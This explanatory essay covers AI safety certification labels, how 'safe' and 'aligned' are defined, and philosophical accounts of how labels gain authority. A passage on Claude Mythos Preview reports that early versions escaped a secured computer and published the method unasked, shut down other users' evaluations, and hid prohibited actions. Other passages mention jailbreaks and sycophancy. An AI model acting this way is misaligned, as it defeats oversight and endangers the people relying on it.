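# How AI safety certification labels such as "safe" or "aligned" acquire meaning and authority

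## What is a certification label, and which ones exist for AI?

A certification label is a public mark or phrase that an organisation uses to declare that a named thing or person has met a stated standard. Labels can apply to electric kettles, farms and accountants, and in recent years also to AI systems and the companies that build them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by a group of academics, auditors and technology firms, defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified requirements, usually by issuing a mark or label.

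Such labels let people rely on an examination that somebody else carried out. A bank that wants an AI system to answer its customers' emails can rarely inspect the system's safeguards itself, so it may ask the vendor for a certificate. Most AI certification is voluntary, but a government can also make it a condition of release. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) notes that certification then amounts to a licence, and considers it impractical to require this of every AI system. Developers now call for certification too. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, asked for a certification process that would keep pace with the technology.

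### One certificate from start to finish

In March 2026 the American product-testing company UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates under its AI safety programme. One went to Qcells, a clean-energy company, for software that plans how a data centre uses electricity.

Every certificate depends on a standard, and the body that writes the standard and the rules for granting the label is called the scheme owner. UL is the scheme owner for UL 3115, a set of safety requirements for AI-based products. It published them on 31 October 2025, according to UL Solutions' announcement of the certification service. UL classes the document as an "Outline of Investigation", which precedes a full standard and can be revised quickly. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes requirements that cover technical matters such as robustness, ethical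 matters such as bias and privacy, and governance matters such as record-keeping.

Qcells and UL then had to settle the scope, meaning the version of the system, the uses, the hazards and the period that the verdict covers. UL announced that it had certified the Qcells Energy Management System, but UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* shows that UL assessed only one AI-based control component inside that system.

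The auditor examines the evidence, and in this case the auditors were UL's own assessors. They compared Qcells' documents with the requirements, checked whether the company's working practice matched its paperwork, and watched demonstrations of the product, including how it behaved when something failed. The software drafts energy plans that a human operator must approve before any equipment responds, so the assessors also looked at the approval step, the record of reasons for each plan, and whether operators could undo a change. Outsiders can't easily tell how deep the examination went. The case study lists stress testing and tests that the customer performed. But two months after the announcement, UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company was delivering its AI services "entirely through document review". Both accounts can be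 true only if Qcells ran the tests and UL only watched them and read the results.

The certifier, here UL again, then decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw the label. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), a successful applicant receives an assessment report and a certificate of compliance that lasts three years. Displaying the UL Mark requires separate written permission. UL limits its liability to the fees the customer paid.

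Once the label is public, others can act on it without repeating the examination. These relying parties might be a data-centre operator choosing software or an insurer setting a premium. Some schemes keep a public register where relying parties can confirm that a label is genuine. This precaution is sensible because *RAI Certification* (RAI means "responsible AI"), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists forgery among the drawbacks of AI certificates.

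UL withdraws a certificate before its three years are up if the holder modifies the product without telling UL, fails a yearly audit or misuses the mark, or if the requirements behind the certificate are no longer valid. Holders must report every change to the product, which is a greater burden for software than for kettles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them.

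UL wrote the requirements, examined the evidence and made the decision. In many other schemes, separate bodies do these jobs, and a higher body accredits the certifier. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. People often confuse it with certification, which is the certifier's judgement of the AI company. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand accredited A Good Certification Group, an Australian company, in September 2026. The company may now certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and is one of only four certifiers that this accreditor has approved to do so.

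### Who does the checking

In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product and announces the result, as AI developers do when they publish test results alongside a new model. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines the product before buying it. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both seller and buyer examines it. Certification in the strict sense requires a third-party assessment.

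Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer knows its own system best but has an interest in the outcome, while outsiders without that interest often lack the access they need to assess the risk. They propose audits by independent experts who can see confidential material. They also distinguish several terms that marketing copy conflates. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. An audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that provides assurance about claims or about compliance with a standard. How much confidence it justifies depends on the auditor's access and effort. An auditor may deliver a report without issuing a certificate.

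Customers still need to do their own checks on a certified product. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to find out exactly which product, model versions, connected tools and data flows the auditor covered. He cautions that if a vendor's report refers vaguely to "the agent", the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

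### What the certificate is about

CSIRO lists six things that a certifier can certify: an AI system, a component, a development process, a developer, an operator or an organisation. Certifying one of them does not certify the others, and most misreadings of AI labels start with the assumption that it does.

ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. It requires the company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), though it adds that several of the largest hold them only for parts of their AI operations. Private certifiers, not ISO, issue the certificates, and a companion standard, described in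 iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for these certifiers. The *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) of one certifier, UL Solutions, exclude any guarantee of the "safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system". A company that manages its risks as the standard prescribes can therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

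Product certification covers the product being sold, as in the Qcells case. A model is narrower. It is the trained network on which a company may build many products, and it can be harmless in one product and risky in another. Brinsa contrasts an assistant that drafts an email for a person to review with one that is allowed to send the email, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both use the same model, so a single approval of the model would hide the most important difference between them.

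The broadest assessments would cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of the leading developers should examine each company's security, its safety decisions and the systems it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They present this as a long-term goal. They propose four grades of audit and judge the two most demanding not yet feasible.

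### The main labels

Besides ISO/IEC 42001 and UL 3115, three kinds of label come up often in discussions of AI safety.

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, systems that take actions such as calling other software or changing a customer's account. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard contains more than fifty controls against failures such as leaked data, invented answers and unauthorised actions. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues every certificate, while outside auditors examine the vendor's policies and procedures. Certification takes roughly four to ten weeks and typically covers specific products, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The standard does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor decides which of its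 systems to submit.

Manufacturers use the CE marking to declare that a product meets European Union law. The EU's AI Act extends it to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider checks its own system and applies the marking, which is then a first-party declaration with legal force. For some others, including certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices, a "notified body", an outside examiner that the authorities have approved, must take part. For AI, the marking is still mostly in the future because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding high-risk obligations until 2027 and 2028, according to CEPA.

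Some developers also assign safety levels to their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3. The number refers to how strict the company's safeguards are, so a higher level indicates a more dangerous model, not a safer one.

| Label | Object | Who decides | Meaning | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's system for managing AI, within a stated scope | A private certifier, usually an accredited one | The company's management of AI meets the standard | Typically three years, with yearly audits |
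| AIUC-1 certificate | Specific AI agent products | AIUC, using its own tests and outside auditors' reports | The agent's safeguards meet the standard | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| UL Mark for AI Safety | An AI-based product or component | UL Solutions | The product met the requirements of UL 3115 when UL assessed it | Three years, with yearly audits |
| CE marking | A high-risk AI system | The provider, with a notified body for some systems | The provider declares that the system meets EU law | No fixed term for the mark; a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment |
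| Developer's safety level | A model and the safeguards around it | The developer | The developer applies a given set of safeguards | Until the developer revises it |

None of these labels certifies that an AI system is "safe" or "aligned". The nearest is the UL Mark for AI Safety, but Slone says that UL's role is "not to declare AI 'safe' in a broad sense" and that a certificate applies to one version, one use and one point in time. UL also forbids holders to advertise that UL is "endorsing or certifying the Product" or guaranteeing any aspect of it. Taken literally, this rule would stop Qcells from repeating UL's own announcement of the "first certifications for AI-enabled products". Presumably UL wants holders to claim only compliance with UL 3115. A Qcells executive went slightly further, saying that the certificate shows that collaboration between people and AI agents on energy planning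 "can be safe".

The word "aligned" is less established in certification. AI researchers use it, roughly, for a system that pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Certifiers usually use "alignment" to mean conformity with a document. UL, for example, credited its first two certificate holders with "demonstrating alignment with UL 3115". Other schemes use different favorable terms. The British media auditor ABC and its partner AAM offer a certificate for "ethical AI", which they announced in ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*.

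Organisations and commentators interpret the AIUC-1 label differently, despite the certifier's careful wording. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public register of technology vendors, introduced the label to its register as a way to find companies that "have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". BSI, a British firm that audits applicants, makes a weaker claim tied to a purpose in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, where it promises to help show that agents are safe "enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Fin denies that the certificate guarantees safety and calls it an assessment of controls at one point in time. Zeltser treats it as useful evidence that somebody tested those controls.

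In November 2026, the finance-software company BlackLine presented itself as the first business of its type to earn the AIUC-1 label (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). One buyer may take the label to mean that an agent is safe, while another may take it to mean that an auditor checked some safeguards last spring. Both may sign the same contract because of the label, and neither has any reason to notice that they disagree about its meaning until a certified agent causes harm.

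## What do "safe" and "aligned" mean before anyone certifies them?

Two buyers can read different things into one certificate partly because the words behind it are incomplete. Someone who calls an AI system "safe" has not yet made a claim that anyone could check. To make one, they must specify five things: the version of the system, the hazard, the setting in which people will use it, the level of risk they will tolerate, and the period. The complete claim is that the probability of a harm H from system S, in setting U and over period T, does not exceed a tolerated level r:

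P(H | S, U, T) ≤ r

A certificate's scope consists of the version, hazard, setting and period it covers. How much risk to tolerate is a separate choice that examining the system more closely will not settle. Certifiers also can't honestly set that level at zero. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude there that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Because results can change with the tools, memory and software around a model, they also ask evaluators to document the system's version, the environment, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the test results to a real risk.

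### One model, different verdicts

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its announcement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "safe for general use" and made it available to everyone. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

The safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

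Suppose the hazard is a cyberattack carried out with the model's help. Anthropic considers the model safe for the public when the classifiers are running. It warns that without them, the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". But it accepts the risk of running the model without the cyber classifiers if only vetted defenders can use it. The trained network is the same in all three cases. Removing the classifiers changes the version of the system, and restricting access changes the setting.

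Whether a model is judged safe also depends on the hazard. Anthropic planned to give selected life scientists a version of Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. A statement that this version is "safe for researchers" would be hard to interpret unless it named the hazard.

Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Participants in a bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. "Safe for general use" therefore means that Anthropic judged the remaining risk acceptable. A hospital that fears a cyberattack might accept all of Anthropic's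 test results and still set a different limit.

The period matters because both systems and evidence change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the June release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* records that the company revised Fable 5's biology safeguards after the release to reduce false alarms, so even the name "Fable 5" covers more than one configuration. In September, Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models, again limiting Mythos to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With that release, it also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing its own greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents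 in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Which harms count as safety problems?

People disagree about which hazards the word "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three accounts in *What Is AI Safety?* The two philosophers are writing about the boundaries of a research field, but anyone who writes a safety standard for products must also choose which hazards to include.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in how many researchers and organisations describe their own work, even where they officially endorse something broader. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety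 is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and reduces the risk, so work counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods.

The accounts give different verdicts on two hard cases.

| Account | A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men | A chatbot that could help someone build a biological weapon |
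|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | A safety problem | A safety problem |
| Catastrophic Conception | Marginal, or not a safety problem | A safety problem, provided that current models count |
| Engineering Conception | A safety problem where engineering methods can find and reduce the bias | A safety problem where engineering methods can find and reduce the danger |

Under the Catastrophic Conception, the hiring tool could unfairly reject thousands of women without raising a safety question. The Engineering Conception includes the team that measures the tool's rejection rates but excludes the people who debate which differences in those rates are unjust, even though the engineers need that question settled before they know what to measure.

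Even the Safety Conception does not cover every problem with the tool. A rejected applicant may want an explanation to help her challenge the decision, or compensation for the job she lost. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat such demands as matters of transparency and justice, which are valuable even when they prevent no future harm. They also place questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety, presumably including whether an employer should let software choose its staff at all. A certificate could therefore truthfully call the tool safe even if none of these issues had been resolved.

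The weapons case is easier, since almost everyone would call it a safety problem, but two of the accounts handle it poorly. The Catastrophic Conception's emphasis on future systems is already dated. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers, based on their own evaluations, can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The Engineering Conception covers the filters that block dangerous answers and the tests that try to break them, but it leaves out proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them, even though licensing might prevent the same attack.

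In defense of the Safety Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it explains what unites the field. They reason that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the contents of its training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different disciplines. They also expect the conception to reduce harm, because a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent should do better than one that excludes some harms or methods from the start. They add that a developer who equates safety with distant catastrophes can talk about it at length while resisting effective regulation.

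An obvious objection is that work on catastrophes would lose priority. They reply that such work would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it has no more merit than other work. This reply assumes that the community ranks projects correctly. If it does, restricting its choices can only make matters worse. But funders make mistakes, and a field devoted to rare disasters may protect research that would otherwise lose out every year to work on visible, everyday harms.

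Whichever account is best for research, a certifier can examine only some hazards for any one product, even if it accepts that bias, privacy violations and weapons all belong to safety. The broader its definition of safety, the more the word "safe" on a certificate will overstate what was checked, unless the certificate lists the hazards examined.

### Aligned with what?

"Aligned" is also incomplete on its own, because a system has to be aligned with something. Bengio and colleagues observe that the AI literature defines the term in many ways, not all of them compatible. A common definition, they say, requires an AI's goals, values and behaviours to be consistent with those that its "human creators or operators" intend. But creators and operators may intend different things.

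The hiring tool can be aligned with one target and misaligned with another. Suppose an employer tells it to find applicants who resemble the firm's most successful employees, nearly all of whom are men. If the tool ranks men higher, it is aligned with its user's instruction. If the developer's policy prohibits discrimination, the same ranking is misaligned with the developer's intentions, and it may well be illegal. Whether the ranking is aligned with "human values" is unclear because people disagree about what makes a selection fair. Bengio and colleagues call disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", although they point out that there are accepted institutional ways to settle such disputes, including voting.

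The targets conflict differently in the weapons case. A chatbot that aims only to satisfy its user would help a terrorist, whereas refusing would fit the developer's wishes, the law and nearly everybody's values. If the user works for a government's weapons programme, the programme may be legal in that country, but the developer may still want the chatbot to refuse.

Even a single target of alignment can be ambiguous. A user has instructions, momentary reactions and long-term interests, and a system can serve one at the expense of another. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can unintentionally teach a chatbot to pander to users' opinions by training it to say things users approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed excessive flattery in its model GPT-4o, which was aligned with what some users liked to hear and went on to affirm their unhealthy behaviour, including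 self-harm.

The common definition also mentions goals and values, which researchers can't yet examine with confidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, alignment research therefore covers only behaviour, and much of it defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By this definition, two systems that behave identically are equally aligned, whatever produces the behaviour. It is also unclear whether tests can show how a system will behave outside them.

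Developers' documents reflect this focus on behaviour. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, slightly behind the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and ahead of all other previous Claude models. Used this way, "aligned" ranks a model against others, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

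### Why neither word implies the other

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the gap between alignment and safety. In its April 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model to date by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also said the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

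Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. Likewise, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Its methods are often harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people give it more freedom and less supervision because it is useful.

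These effects can outweigh better alignment. Expected harm is roughly the number of occasions on which a system could do damage, multiplied by the chance that it misbehaves on each occasion and by the average damage when it does. Suppose a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to misbehave on each occasion, but people give it twice as many occasions to do damage and each failure does three times as much. The expected harm is then three times as high (½ × 2 × 3 = 3). These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's argument has this structure.

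The failures that worried Anthropic were rare. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as prohibited and then tried to conceal them. Anthropic found no clear cases of such concealment in the final version, but it still urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

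Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* concludes that alignment "does not necessarily create safety". Its example, Mythos Preview, supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that a better-aligned model can be more dangerous than a worse-aligned one. Mythos Preview was not perfectly aligned, and the risk the article describes came from its remaining misalignment.

A perfectly aligned system could still be unsafe. If its user plans an attack, for example, being aligned with that user makes it dangerous. Honest mistakes are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the dangers of Mythos Preview, excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse from the threat it examines. A medical assistant that miscalculates a dose is misaligned under the broader working definition, "behaves as intended", because nobody intended the error. Under Anthropic's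 narrower approach, the error is a safety problem but not an alignment problem.

A system can also be safe without being aligned. In its risk update, Anthropic estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Strong enough barriers can keep the overall risk low even if the model behaves badly. Limited capability can also keep it low. Anthropic considers this sort of harm very unlikely from models that cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and that work only under close human review. A robotic lawn mower, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of an easily controlled system, does not need to understand its owner's values. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

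To judge whether a system will cause harm, a buyer needs to know about its abilities, its permissions and the barriers around it, as well as its alignment. A certificate showing that the barriers work would not show how the system would behave without them.

### Using the law to define "aligned"

One way to define "aligned" is to use a standard that is already written down. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Unlike regulation of AI companies, this approach applies the legal standard to the system's own conduct. For instance, an AI salesperson would avoid statements that would be fraudulent if a human made them, whether or not fraud law applies to software.

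Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments could make certification a condition for deploying certain systems in high-risk areas. Before and after release, a public body, or a private one with government approval, would evaluate how well the system complies with the law. They note that prominent US and EU regulations do not currently require such tests.

The main attraction of using law to define "aligned" is legitimacy. Companies write most of the documents that guide AI behaviour today, with little public input, whereas democratic legislatures and courts make law through procedures that citizens can observe and influence. Law is also more detailed. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules for its models illustrate the principle "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. Courts have spent generations applying general rules to particular disputes.

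Before anyone can certify a system as "legally aligned", someone has to decide which country's law applies, which areas of law matter, how to interpret them, and how certain it must be that the system complies. If a company in one country builds a hiring tool, runs it on servers in another and sells it to an employer in a third, the certificate would have to name the jurisdiction. It would also need a date, since legislatures amend laws and courts reinterpret them. Methods for checking compliance are at an early stage, and several existing tests cover only narrow areas, such as the EU's data protection law or its AI Act.

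Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI. Many harmful acts are legal, and lawmakers wrote most rules for human beings. Conduct that is harmless in one person may become harmful when AI agents do it at enormous speed and scale, and legal concepts such as intent are difficult to apply to software. Strict obedience can also do harm, for example if a self-driving ambulance stays within the speed limit when a patient needs urgent care.

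A certificate would give developers a reason to train their systems to pass the test. Kolt and colleagues warn that such training might inadvertently produce systems that break the law in ways that are hard to detect, or that exploit loopholes while obeying the law's wording. They recommend supplementing standard tests with adversarial ones that look for violations the standard tests miss.

Unjust laws are the hardest problem for the proposal. Kolt and colleagues insist that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. A certifier would then need some basis for deciding which laws a system should disobey. They mention international human rights law as one possible basis, but warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. The certifier would still have to judge values, which the appeal to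 law should have made unnecessary.

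## How does a certificate create a status, and can a certified system be unsafe?

A certificate can be based on the same examination as a test report, but besides recording what an auditor found, it can change what people are allowed to do. It can allow a hospital to buy a system, or a manufacturer to sell it in Europe, even though the system itself has not changed. Philosophers have long asked how a declaration can have such effects, mostly with money, marriage and property in mind. Their answers also explain how a system can hold a valid certificate and still be dangerous.

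### "X counts as Y in C"

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argues that people create facts of this kind by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in C", where X is an ordinary thing, Y is a status and C is a context. For example, certain printed bills (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C).

In *What is Money?*, Smit, Buekens and du Plessis retell one of Searle's examples. A tribe builds a wall around its territory, which at first keeps strangers out because they can't get past it. Over the years it wears down to a line of stones that anyone could step over. If the neighbours still recognise the line as a boundary, the stones keep them out through that status instead of physically. AI systems have both kinds of protection. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works whether or not anyone believes in it, but a certificate works only if people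 recognise it.

Searle distinguishes the "constitutive" rules behind such statuses from "regulative" rules, which govern activities that already exist. People were driving before anyone set a speed limit, which is a regulative rule, but nobody could checkmate an opponent without the constitutive rules of chess. Constitutive rules also create rights, duties, permissions and authorisations, which Searle calls powers. These give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A hospital manager who wants to buy a cheaper, uncertified system has a reason not to, much as someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it after losing interest.

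### How to turn a rule into a label

In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala agree that statuses exist but deny that statuses need a special kind of rule. They use a story about land to try to derive a constitutive rule from a plain rule of conduct.

Suppose a farmer wants to plant a field and a herder wants to graze cattle on it. Each can use the field or stay off. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the farmer and the second is its value to the herder.

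| | Herder uses the field | Herder stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer uses the field** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Farmer stays off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the field, they fight, which is the worst outcome for both. If both stay off, the field goes to waste. If one uses it and the other stays away, neither could do better by changing course alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Having two such equilibria is a problem because each person prefers a different one.

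The farmer and the herder can solve the problem if both follow the same strategy of using the field when they arrive first and staying off when the other does. Neither gains by deviating, because the latecomer who enters anyway gets 0 instead of 1, and the first arrival who stays off gets 1 instead of 2. If each arrives first about half the time, each averages 1.5, which is better than fighting or leaving the field empty.

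Some animals do this too. A male speckled wood butterfly that reaches a patch of sunlight first nearly always keeps it when a rival arrives. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution because butterflies, unlike people, can't put their pattern into words or invent a different one. Hindriks and Guala therefore define an institution as a set of rules that people can state and have reason to follow as long as others do.

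The farmer and the herder might state theirs like this:

- **Plain rule:** Whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to use it exclusively.

Hindriks and Guala now introduce a new word, "property*". The asterisk is a reminder that real property involves more than a right of use. They cut the plain rule in two and complete each half with the new word:

- **Base rule:** If a person first occupies a piece of land, it is her property*.
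- **Status rule:** If land is a person's property*, she has the right to use it exclusively.

The base rule gives the condition for having the status (first occupation counts as ownership), and the status rule gives the consequences (ownership carries a right). Together they have the structure of Searle's formula.

Hindriks and Guala use two tests of a rigorous definition from the logician Nuel Belnap to show that they have added only a word. The first, eliminability, requires that people can remove the new term and say the same thing in words they already understood. The second, conservativeness, requires that the definition not lead to any new conclusion that can be stated without the term. "Property*" passes both tests. Removing it and joining the base rule to the status rule gives the plain rule again, and anyone who follows those two rules behaves exactly like someone who follows the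 plain rule.

### "Certified safe" and "Grade K"

Hindriks and Guala do not discuss certification, but the same procedure works on an invented rule for hospitals that buy AI systems:

- **Plain rule:** If a system passes test suite T under an accredited auditor, hospitals may buy it.

Now introduce the term "certified safe":

- **Base rule:** If a system passes test suite T under an accredited auditor, it is certified safe.
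- **Status rule:** If a system is certified safe, hospitals may buy it.

The label saves effort once several rules depend on it. Suppose a system can qualify in three ways, and qualifying matters for four purposes: purchase, insurance, staffing and public funding. Without a label, the rulebook needs twelve links, one from each way of qualifying to each purpose. A label reduces this to seven, with three links into the status and four out of it. An insurer can also add an eighth link by offering a discount on "certified safe" systems, perhaps without reading test suite T.

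Both rules could use the label "Grade K" instead of "certified safe". A system that passes T would then be Grade K, and hospitals would be allowed to buy Grade K systems. Hospitals would have the same permissions as before. If the label only linked a condition to a consequence, the choice of words would make no difference.

A nurse who hears that the hospital's new dosing system is certified safe may conclude that it will seldom injure patients, because safe systems seldom do. That reasoning relies on the ordinary meaning of "safe". If the nurse heard instead that the system was Grade K, he or she would probably ask what that meant, because "Grade K" has no ordinary meaning from which to draw such a conclusion.

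The nurse's middle step and the base rule together imply that any system that passes T under an accredited auditor will seldom injure patients. This conclusion doesn't contain the label, and nobody could have derived it from the plain rule, which only covers what hospitals may buy. "Certified safe", as the nurse uses it, therefore fails Belnap's test of conservativeness. The conclusion may still be true, but that depends on how well T predicts injuries in real wards, which somebody would have to investigate.

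The nurse's use of the term also fails the other test. If "certified safe" meant only "passed T under an accredited auditor", she could swap one phrase for the other and her reasoning would sound just as good. But "it's certified safe, so we needn't check its doses" sounds reasonable, while "it passed T, so we needn't check its doses" makes a listener wonder whether T included any doses.

The rulebook defines "certified safe" as precisely as it could define "Grade K", and taken strictly, that definition passes both tests. A scheme owner could correctly say that the nurse has misread a technical term, but that doesn't help the nurse. Hindriks and Guala say that a status term conveys its information assuming people generally accept the stipulated usage, but when a label contains a familiar word, people already have their own usage.

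The scheme owner could better defend the word "safe" by pointing to the rule's purpose. The authorities presumably chose T because they thought it would keep dangerous systems out of hospitals, so the nurse is only inferring what they hoped to achieve. She couldn't infer this from "Grade K". But a test can be meant to ensure safety without providing much evidence of it, and the word "safe" conveys that purpose whether the test is good or bad.

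"Grade K" might not stay neutral. If Grade K systems went ten years with few accidents, nurses would start to infer safety from the letter. That inference would rest on the systems' record, and a run of accidents would undermine it. Nurses can infer safety from the label "certified safe" on the first day, before there is any record.

A change in the base rule can also go unnoticed because the term stays the same. Suppose the health ministry wants to let hospitals replace worn-out units of an old system that nobody ever tested. It could amend the status rule so that hospitals may buy this system as well as certified-safe ones. Or it could amend the base rule so that a system is certified safe if it passes T or if hospitals were already using it before 2025. Both amendments give hospitals the same permission, but the second applies "certified safe" to a system that no auditor has examined.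 A nurse who learned the term the year before has no reason to notice the change.

### Are rules and incentives enough?

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejects the derivation and argues that constitutive rules cannot be reduced to regulative ones. His main objection concerns a step before the new word is introduced. The farmer's and the herder's strategies are instructions to use the field if you came first and stay off if you didn't. The plain rule is supposed to summarise them, but Searle objects that it includes a right they don't contain. Two people can follow matching instructions without either having a right to anything, and a real owner is under no instruction to use her land. He adds that no collection of regulative rules could produce the right, because such rules govern behaviour that already exists, while a constitutive rule creates a new fact by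 declaring it.

The objection is strong against the land story, because the numbers in the table explain only why the herder stays away, not why entering would wrong the farmer. It is weaker against the hospital example, which starts from a permission ("hospitals may buy it") and doesn't claim to derive one. Splitting the rule doesn't change that permission, so the comparison between "certified safe" and "Grade K" holds even if Searle is right. But if he is right, a scheme owner cannot create a permission just by getting everyone into the habit of buying labelled products. Some accepted authority has to grant it, and why anyone defers to that authority is a separate question.

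Smit, Buekens and du Plessis think philosophers don't need any of Searle's apparatus. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with the formula "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X". A traffic light, on this view, is a set of lights that drivers have reason to stop at when they are red. To show that incentives are enough, they imagine two castaways, Alex and Bob, who quarrel. Each threatens to beat the other up if he crosses an imaginary line between two rocks. If both believe the threats, the island has a border, even though they have not jointly accepted anything.

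In *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality*, the same three philosophers define a person as owning a thing if others have reasons not to interfere with her use of it. The reasons can be of any kind, such as fear of the police, social custom or moral belief. They also argue that Searle's account is circular, because defining money as whatever people regard as money doesn't explain what people are regarding it as. Searle accepts that the account is circular but sees nothing wrong with that.

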